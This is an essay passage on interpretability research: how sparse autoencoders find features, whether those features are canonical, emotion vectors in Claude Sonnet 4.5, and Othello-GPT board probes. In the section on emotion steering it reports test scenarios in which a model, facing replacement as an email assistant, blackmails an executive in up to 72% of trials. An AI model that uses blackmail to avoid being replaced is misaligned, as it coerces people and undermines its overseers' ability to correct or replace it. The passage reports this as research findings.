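An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each entry in the list. Researchers call the list a dictionary and each entry a latent. The number for latent i is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a reading vector, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by fᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant c, to approximate the original activation:

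x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c.

Suppose an SAE had learned the cat and happy directions from the earlier example. Its encoder could take the dot products of the activation (2.6, 0.8) with the vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which gives strengths of 2 and 1. The decoder would then rebuild the activation exactly, as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8).

Nobody tells an SAE which directions to look for. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to reduce a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

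loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the number of active latents and their strengths, and λ sets its weight. In the cat example, the error is 0 and the penalty is 3λ. Without a penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could rebuild the same activations in countless ways. Researchers also fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A newer design, the TopK SAE, replaces this penalty with a rule that keeps the k strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

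If a model builds each activation from a few of its many features, the sparsest accurate description of its activations should recover those features.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known results come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

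Many latents were easy to name. One responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Templeton and colleagues had another model rate how well about 1,000 of the latent's activations fitted the label, and the strong activations all fitted well. To test whether the label also predicted the latent's effects, they fixed the latent at ten times its highest recorded value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public try a version of the model with this latent turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, this version would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

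A latent for errors in code provides better evidence, because the tests could have ruled out the label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the latent responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme but not to the same typo in English prose. It also responded to division by zero, so it was not just a detector of typos in code. Turning the latent up caused the model to produce a false error message for correct code, and turning it down caused the model to ignore a real bug and give the output that the correct program would have produced. The label, which the researchers had chosen by looking at inputs, also predicted the effects of these interventions.

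Results like these are the strongest case for atomism as a research programme. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls each latent a "candidate atomic unit", whose activation measures how much of the unit is present and whose direction specifies what the unit represents. On this view, researchers can find, name, test and use a feature without first understanding the others.

The labels are less exact than they sound. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Its weaker activations include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, so the label fits only its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues also had trouble measuring how reliably a latent responds when its concept is present. The bridge experiment set the latent far above any activation they had recorded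 in ordinary text, so it is weak evidence about what the latent does at normal strengths.

### Unique, complete and atomic

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, with no equally good variants; complete, with every necessary feature included; and atomic, with no unit that divides into smaller ones. A set can contain many good features without meeting these conditions.

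The Claude dictionaries had already raised doubts about two of these points. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. The largest dictionary also had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. It was unclear whether larger dictionaries were dividing up information the smaller ones had already captured or adding new information.

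Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes using a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Because an SAE's output is a sum over its latents, they could add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

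Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified each latent by the cosine similarity between its direction and those in the smaller dictionary. They called it a novel latent if every similarity was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, or about 43%, were novel relative to the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

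The researchers moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping related groups of reconstruction latents. Error fell on average at each step, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. But some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which splitting alone doesn't explain. The larger SAE seemed to combine features as well as divide them.

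### Taking Einstein apart

To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 SAE dictionaries, treating each direction as if it were an activation. This second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, had only 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction.

A latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. A latent for the Android operating system divided into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that these divisions made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with a dictionary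 of about the same size. This suggests the larger dictionary had combined features that the smaller one represented separately.

This decomposition does not show that the concept of Einstein consists of the other concepts. Many people have been famous German scientists, so these pieces do not single him out. Across the whole dictionary, the meta-latents left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained, and some of what distinguishes one scientist from another may be in that remainder. Einstein's pieces also included one for words that start with a capital E, which is a fact about spelling. The experiment concerns the format and the choice of units, so it is compatible with both views of content. An atomist can say that the direction carries associations because they help the model predict the next word, while the concept gets its meaning elsewhere, and a conceptual role theorist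 can say that those associations help make it the concept of Einstein.

### Why nine latents can cost less than six

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why an SAE would combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, and every input is one shape in one colour. The SAE's dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". A sparsity penalty favours the nine because each input then activates one latent instead of two, even though the six look like the better description.

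Suppose the six directions are at right angles and a blue square has strength 1 along both "blue" and "square". The smaller dictionary uses two latents at strength 1, so its penalty is 2λ. In the larger dictionary, the "blue square" latent points halfway between the two directions. The activation has length √2, so this latent alone reconstructs it at a strength of about 1.41, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the larger dictionary has the lower loss for any positive λ. Training a TopK SAE tends to favor the combined latent too, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

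This case also shows a limit of the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, which assumes that the inputs include every combination of K features. Here K is 2, and six features make 15 possible pairs, but only nine occur because nothing is both red and blue or both square and round. The assumption therefore fails, and a rival dictionary describes every input with a single latent. Mutually exclusive properties are common, so the assumption is a strong one.

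The nine latents still contain information about the six. "Blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of the four latents that share its colour or shape, and 0 with the other four. A researcher who read the nine labels one at a time would miss this pattern, but a meta-SAE could use it to recover the colours and shapes. In this dictionary, much of the information about how the model represents coloured shapes is in the relations between the latents.

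### Retraining from a different start

A more direct test of uniqueness is to train an SAE twice with different seeds. The seed is a number that determines the random weights at the start of training. If there is one right dictionary and training finds it, changing the seed should change only the order of the entries.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the two SAEs' latents one-to-one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even when they compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical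 SAE had no match in any of the others.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to "the" and other common words in legal and formal documents, and its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its counterpart in the other dictionary was only 0.27. A clear label alone therefore does not show that a latent belongs to a unique list.

More recent results show greater overlap between SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE had a match in another about 75% of the time. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These SAEs had half as many latents as the ones trained on Pythia, and the researchers compared only decoder directions, which may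 explain part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as the number of latents grows.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Removing stable latents worsened it far more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely those are active. The descriptions of the unstable latents more often concerned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

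The researchers also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of those latents could still score well, but few of the latents were stable across seeds. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned than a plausible label is. Atomists can cite the stable half of the dictionary and the similar recurrence Peng and colleagues found across dictionaries of different lengths. Neither result shows that the stable latents are indivisible, since a latent for blue squares could also reappear every time.

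### Would a longer catalogue explain more?

The Claude latents are good evidence for what Smith called the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions. They are not much evidence for the strong version, that all features are directions, because the method used to find them can find only directions.

The London boroughs show how an argument can rely on the strong version without anyone noticing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* takes the missing latents as a sign that the model has many more features than the SAE found. It estimates that finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary of about a billion working latents. Smith replies that the missing latents support this conclusion only if a model must give each thing it knows its own direction. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he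 gives the example of a chess player who moves knights correctly. The player may know the rule through a collection of habits, with no single item that represents it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* itself notes that features can combine to identify something that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City.

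Smith also doubts that a longer list of latents is a better explanation. A large enough SAE could have one latent for every activation in its training data. It would be perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible, but it would explain nothing. Smith compares this to a Borges character with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and cannot see why this defeats the purpose of a number system. Similarly, giving each of nine coloured shapes its own name hides the fact that any colour can go with any shape. A label can also postpone the explanation, since finding a latent for Arabic does not explain how the model recognizes Arabic.

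This objection applies to catalogues that contain only labels. An atomist can add an account of how the entries interact and still hold that each entry has its meaning independently of the others.

### Is the tool at fault?

An atomist's most natural reply is that the models do have canonical units and the SAEs fail to find them. The blue-square example supports this reply, because the loss is lower with nine latents even though the model is assumed to use six features. Evidence that stability depends on the SAE's design also supports it. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, though their reconstructions were worse than those of TopK SAEs with similar sparsity.

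Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A few directions are enough to describe any point in a plane, and many choices work about equally well. The individual directions of the unstable latents in GPT-2 also changed with the seed, while the region they covered stayed much the same. The artificial data had true features by construction, so instability doesn't prove that a model has none. But in a real model nobody knows the true features in advance, and if several dictionaries fit equally well, the activations alone cannot show which is right.

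More data may not settle the matter either. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after training on 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features under certain conditions. But one condition is that the best possible SAEs all have the same features, which is much of what the atomist hoped to show.

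A better tool might make the units more atomic. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE together with a meta-SAE and penalized any direction that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5% and raised a score for how well descriptions fitted the latents from 0.230 to 0.248. The new SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too", where an ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too". The gains were small, and the squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A stronger penalty made reconstruction much worse and the latents' activity more correlated. Levinson suggests that too strong a penalty separates directions even when they overlap because of real structure in the data.

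That result matters for another reply, which is that an ideal dictionary would leave no structure between its entries. If such structure is a sign that the entries are not yet basic, then a meta-SAE that finds it is helping the search for atoms. The six colour and shape latents seem to meet this standard, because their directions are all at right angles. But they are still related, since "red" is never active at the same time as "blue". The researcher must therefore say which relations an ideal dictionary should lack. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together in the same proportion. The language-model latents also have structure that looks informative. Around the Golden Gate Bridge latent are latents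 for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and further away are Lake Tahoe and Yosemite. (Curved families of concepts, such as the days of the week, are a further problem for a list of separate directions.)

Atomism about content does not require an ideal dictionary, since Fodor could accept that DOG and WOLF have similar directions. If researchers found such a dictionary, the atomist would be right that there are indivisible units, but it would still be an open question whether a unit's content depends on its relations to other units.

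The most modest reply is that units can be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task, and even Levinson allows that a single latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry. I find this reply the most convincing, but accepting it means giving up a large part of the original programme. A latent can work for steering even if it isn't on the one correct list of units, but guaranteeing that a model will never lie would require a list with nothing important missing.

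### SAE practice in late 2026

Researchers still use SAEs widely but now make more limited claims about them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the model's true features. It also recommends reporting how stable latents are across seeds, and checking that removing a latent removes the behaviour and that activating it alone produces the behaviour. The survey suggests that probes and other supervised methods may be more reliable for concepts chosen in advance, which leaves SAEs mainly as a way to discover features nobody thought to look for.

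A latent can fail to activate on some inputs that its label covers. In feature absorption, this happens because a more specific latent represents those inputs instead. For example, a latent for words that start with "s" may not activate on "short" if another latent represents that word. Someone who used the first latent as a detector would miss such cases, and looking at its strongest examples would not reveal the problem.

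Researchers also have no settled way to evaluate SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, with one trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the larger run, but just 2% of the latents strictly matched. With 50 million, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the individual latents would reappear in another run. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined the standard set of tests for SAEs and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, and that even the most reliable did poorly at distinguishing variants of the same design.

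Some researchers have also stopped assuming that each latent has a single counterpart. Suppose a San Francisco latent splits evenly into eleven that keep its direction but respond to different inputs. Each of the eleven matches the original perfectly in direction, but its similarity in activity is only √(1/11), or about 0.30. Suvorikova and colleagues divide each latent's total activity among its counterparts in the other dictionary, rather than choosing one match, so that the overall dissimilarity is as low as possible. Because all the latents in one dictionary must share the same counterparts in the other, the match for any one of them depends partly on the rest.

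## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, by collecting text about each emotion and averaging the activations it produced. With a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, researchers get the directions first and then have to work out what each one stands for. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues could change the model's behaviour by steering with one emotion's vector at a time. They also found that the vectors as a set resemble psychologists' map of human emotions. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the results do not settle whether the model feels anything.

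### From stories to vectors

The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories across all emotions. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so a story about fear might describe numb fingers and shallow breathing.

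The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged the results across all the stories for each emotion. These averages had a lot in common because the stories were all short fiction on the same topics, so the researchers subtracted the mean across all the emotions from each one. Finally, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that explained half the variance in those activations, and removed those components from every vector.

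If aᵢ is the average activation for emotion i, m is the mean of the 171 averages, and P is the operation that removes the neutral components, the emotion vector is

vᵢ = P(aᵢ − m).

### Steering with one vector

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and only the dose varied. Anthropic reports that as the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

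To find out whether the vectors also affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings". They asked the model to choose between two activities at a time and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They also measured how active each vector was while the model read about each activity. The Elo scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the activation of "blissful" and −0.74 with that of "hostile".

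The researchers then added a vector while the model read half of the activities, but not the other half. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would be chosen about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15% of the time after losing 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the vector's earlier correlation with preference. This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices, because measurements made without changing the model predicted the effects of steering it.

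However, the intervention was strong, with an added vector half as long as a typical activation. In a separate test at the same strength, the researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people. With "blissful" added, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore occur because the model was no longer responding to the activity described.

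The results for the 35 vectors are also not independent. A vector's correlation with preference depends largely on how pleasant the emotion is (r = 0.76), so a single scale of pleasantness could produce much of the pattern. The "blissful" vector might then affect preference because bliss is pleasant, not because of anything particular to bliss.

Another experiment suggests that the vectors differ in more than pleasantness. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of trials. Adding "desperate" at a much lower strength, a twentieth of the typical activation's length, raised the rate to 72%, and adding "calm" at that strength lowered it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, which pleasantness alone cannot explain. Suppressing "desperate" also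 reduced it, while suppressing "nervous" increased it, although both are unpleasant, agitated states.

### Valence and arousal

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that similar emotions have vectors with high cosine similarity. They used a standard clustering method to sort the 171 vectors into ten recognizable groups. One group contains 25 kinds of anger and irritation, while another contains only "amused" and "playful".

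The first principal component explains about a quarter of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains about 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. Psychologists call these axes valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or energetic it is). Across 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66.

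The researchers did not find this arrangement especially surprising, since even word embeddings contain similar structure. To test how much of it is there from the start, Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without training as an assistant. He found similar correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. He then repeated it using only the fixed list of numbers that the model assigns to each token before its first layer. Valence already had a correlation of 0.48, and "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Much of the arrangement therefore reflects which words Claude uses in stories about each emotion, as the distributional hypothesis predicts. Arousal had a correlation of only 0.18 at that stage, so most of the arousal structure depends on later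 processing.

The evidence for the arousal axis is also weaker than the evidence for the valence axis. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, arousal no longer fell on the second component in two of the three sets. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak correlations with valence of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. Correlations with arousal never exceeded 0.21 with stories written by one of the models, but reached 0.45 with stories written by the other. The axes that appear therefore depend partly on which emotions researchers include and which model writes the stories.

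The individual vectors are also not always easy to tell apart. Hollowell collected the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of 16 fear-related vectors in Gemma. The 320 results contained only 72 distinct peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Someone who labelled these vectors by their top examples would probably give many of them the same name.

### Joy compared with what?

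Subtracting the mean makes each vector a comparison with the other emotions on the list. Suppose each activation has just two numbers, pleasantness and intensity, and the averages are (5, 2) for joy, (5, 0) for calm and (1, 2) for anger.

If the list contains only joy and calm, the mean is (5, 1) and the joy vector is (5, 2) − (5, 1) = (0, 1). If it contains only joy and anger, the mean is (3, 2) and the joy vector is (2, 0). The two joy vectors are at right angles, although the model's activations for joy are the same in both cases. Steering with the first would make an activation more intense, and steering with the second would make it more pleasant. The joy vector depends on which other emotions are on the list, much as Saussure thought the value of *sheep* depends on English also having the word *mutton*.

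The difference between two emotion vectors does not depend on the list, because the mean cancels out:

vᵢ − vⱼ = P(aᵢ − m) − P(aⱼ − m) = P(aᵢ − aⱼ).

If we ignore P, the vectors for joy and anger are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) when those are the only two emotions, and their difference is (4, 0). Adding calm changes the vectors to about (1.33, 0.67) and (−2.67, 0.67), but their difference is still (4, 0). The distance between two emotions' vectors therefore doesn't depend on which other emotions are on the list.

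The cosine similarity between two emotion vectors depends on which other emotions are on the list, because the mean over the list is subtracted from each vector. For joy and anger, it is −1 with two emotions on the list, about −0.76 with three, and about 0.75 without subtracting the mean. After the subtraction the vectors add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative similarities whatever the concepts are. The finding that emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, have negative cosine similarities is therefore informative only about which pairs are negative.

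Other researchers use other contrasts. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes a study that compared each emotion with neutral text. If neutral text had an average of (3, 0) in the example, this method would give a joy vector of (2, 2), which points in yet another direction. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) pools positive passages and negative passages to build a single vector for valence.

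An atomist can reply that, in practice, each emotion's vector depends very little on any other single emotion on the list. Adding one emotion to a list of 171 moves the mean by 1/172 of the distance from the old mean to the new emotion's vector. If the new emotion is as far from the mean as joy is, the joy vector turns by at most a third of a degree.

This is right about single additions, but the overall makeup of the list still matters. If the list had contained only pleasant emotions, the subtraction would have removed most of the pleasantness from the joy vector, and steering with the result might not have raised the model's preferences.

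The atomist has a better reply, that the causal effect belongs to the vector itself, since adding (2, 0) to an activation has the same effect however someone arrived at those numbers. The subtraction is also a step in the researchers' analysis, and the model's average activation for joy stories would be the same if they had never studied anger. The need for a contrast therefore bears mainly on the unit question. It shows that "the joy vector" is an incomplete description until someone says what joy was compared with, but it doesn't show that the model's concept of joy gets its meaning from anger or calm.

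The steering results do not show the opposite either, because the model still had all its other emotion concepts when the researchers added "blissful".

### What happens to the neighbours?

If the model's emotion concepts form a connected structure, steering with one might also affect those near it. Some of this follows from arithmetic. In Hollowell's Gemma vectors, "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, so adding "afraid" adds 98.7% as much along "scared". The effect on the model's behaviour is less obvious.

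Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with one emotion vector at a time and measured the probability of various emotion words. When the model completed "He feels", each vector made its own word more likely and the other emotion words less likely. When the model completed "I feel", related words often became more likely as well. The "loving" vector raised the probability of "happy", "proud" and "inspired", while the "desperate" vector raised that of "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous".

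The distances between the vectors were the same in both tests, so distance alone does not determine how steering affects an emotion's neighbours. Competition between words may explain the difference. Without steering, the model completed "He feels" with "frustrated and defeated", so it was already likely to name an emotion, and making one emotion word more likely would leave less probability for the others. It completed "I feel" with "engaged and attentive" and added that it was unsure how deep its feelings go, so several emotion words could become more likely together. If so, the drop in the first test does not show that the concepts are independent. When the "loving" vector was added in that test, one continuation said that he felt "happy and proud", which suggests that the concepts are related.

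The replications add little on this point. Hollowell did not test steering, and van der Ben and colleagues left it for future work. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on the larger Gemma 4 31B, tried steering only in the blackmail scenario. The model chose blackmail in 82% of trials with "calm" added, 91% with it subtracted, and 86% without steering. With 100 trials per condition, these differences could be due to chance. A more direct test would add one emotion vector and track the activations along all the others through the later layers.

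### One arrangement in two sets of directions

Sofroniew and colleagues also generated dialogues in which each speaker had a separately chosen emotion. They extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two vectors for each emotion are nearly at right angles, but the cosine similarities among all 171 emotions have a very similar structure in both sets.

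The vectors for the speaker's fear and the other person's fear point in different directions but have matching positions within their own sets. They also have different effects. When the researchers greeted the model, it begged for help if they added the vector for the speaker's fear and replied "You're safe" if they added the one for the other person's fear. This creates a problem for the view that a concept's meaning is its position among other concepts.

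A relational theorist can answer by also counting relations between the two sets of vectors. The vector for the other person's anger is closest to those for the speaker being sorry, guilty and docile, which suggests an apologetic response. These similarities are modest, at 0.36 or less, and they can distinguish the two sets only if the pattern differs in the other direction, from the speaker's emotions to the other person's. The theorist could also appeal to causal role, since the vector for the speaker's fear leads to pleas and the vector for the other person's fear leads to reassurance. An atomist can explain the difference more simply by saying that one vector tracks the speaker's fear and the other tracks someone else's.

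## Probing for Othello boards and sentence structure

Claude's emotion vectors distinguish the current speaker's emotion from the other speaker's. A much smaller network that predicts moves in the board game Othello similarly distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Researchers first probed this network for black and white discs instead, which led them to a different conclusion about the format of its representations.

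### Black and white, or mine and yours

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a version trained without any game that opened on square C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of 0.02%.

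Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activation's numbers, were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

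Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. The best accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that nonlinear probes reached with the black and white labels.

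The labels matter so much because a linear probe cannot convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white. Suppose the model stores a number m, which is 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and a number t, which is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. No weighted sum of m and t can recover the colour, because m = 1 means black on black's turns and white on white's. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. The linear probe's 75% accuracy fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a linear probe that identified all of these and classified the colour of every disc at chance would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time.

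The poor result for black and white was therefore not evidence against a linear format. Nanda and colleagues describe the risk as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player moving, so "mine" and "yours" are more natural categories for a model that predicts both players' moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also looked for a redundant copy of the board. After the researchers removed the directions their probe had used, they trained a new probe, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance.

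To test whether the model relies on this information, both teams changed one square in its internal board and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the new board. Li and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the activations until the output of their nonlinear probe matched the change. The model then made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues did about as well by simply adding a vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors when they switched a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

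Later work has extended the finding and shown some of its limits. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reported accuracies of up to 99% across seven kinds of language model, including Mistral and Llama 2. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, late in a game, Othello-GPT often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board. It may therefore have simpler ways to find moves when few squares are left. In a study by Vafa and colleagues, described in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a version trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. A probe's high accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the model treats the same position the same way each time.

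### Directions, relations or both?

With 64 squares and three possible states for each, the linear probes use 192 directions. As a list, these say nothing about what "C4 is mine" has in common with "C4 is empty" or "C5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for this shared structure. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It also turns each activation into a table of numbers T, and scores how likely square s is to be in state c as

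score = rₛᵀ T f_c.

This probe used 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many learned numbers as the linear probes. When a standard method compressed the 192 directions to the same size, accuracy was only 85%. The square vectors also reflected the board's layout. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were squares that touch it on the board, a much higher share than in two control experiments.

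The 192 directions therefore have a pattern that would not be visible in a list of them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that the model uses separate vectors for squares and states. Steering with either their probe or the linear probes almost eliminated errors, and the two kinds of probe yield nearly the same directions, so steering results cannot show which description is closer to the model's own computation.

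In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found that the pattern can stay the same while the directions change. They trained one model on both ordinary Othello and a version with the names of the squares scrambled. The matching board directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. Rotating one set of directions as a whole raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way.

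The format is both atomistic and relational, since the state of each square lies along a direction and the directions form an organized pattern. This leaves the content question open. "Mine" describes a relation between a disc and a player, but an atomist can accept concepts of relations. For example, whether someone is an uncle depends on other people, but the concept UNCLE could still have its meaning independently of other concepts.

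The board's symmetry is a problem for a purely relational account. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either long diagonal, and these changes swap the four opening squares, C5, D6, E3 and F4, with one another. In random games, each of the four has exactly the same relations to the rest of the board, so those relations cannot determine whether a direction is about C5 or F4. A mixed theory like Ned Block's also allows for links to inputs, so the direction's link to the input "C5" can settle which square it is about.

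### A probe for relations between words

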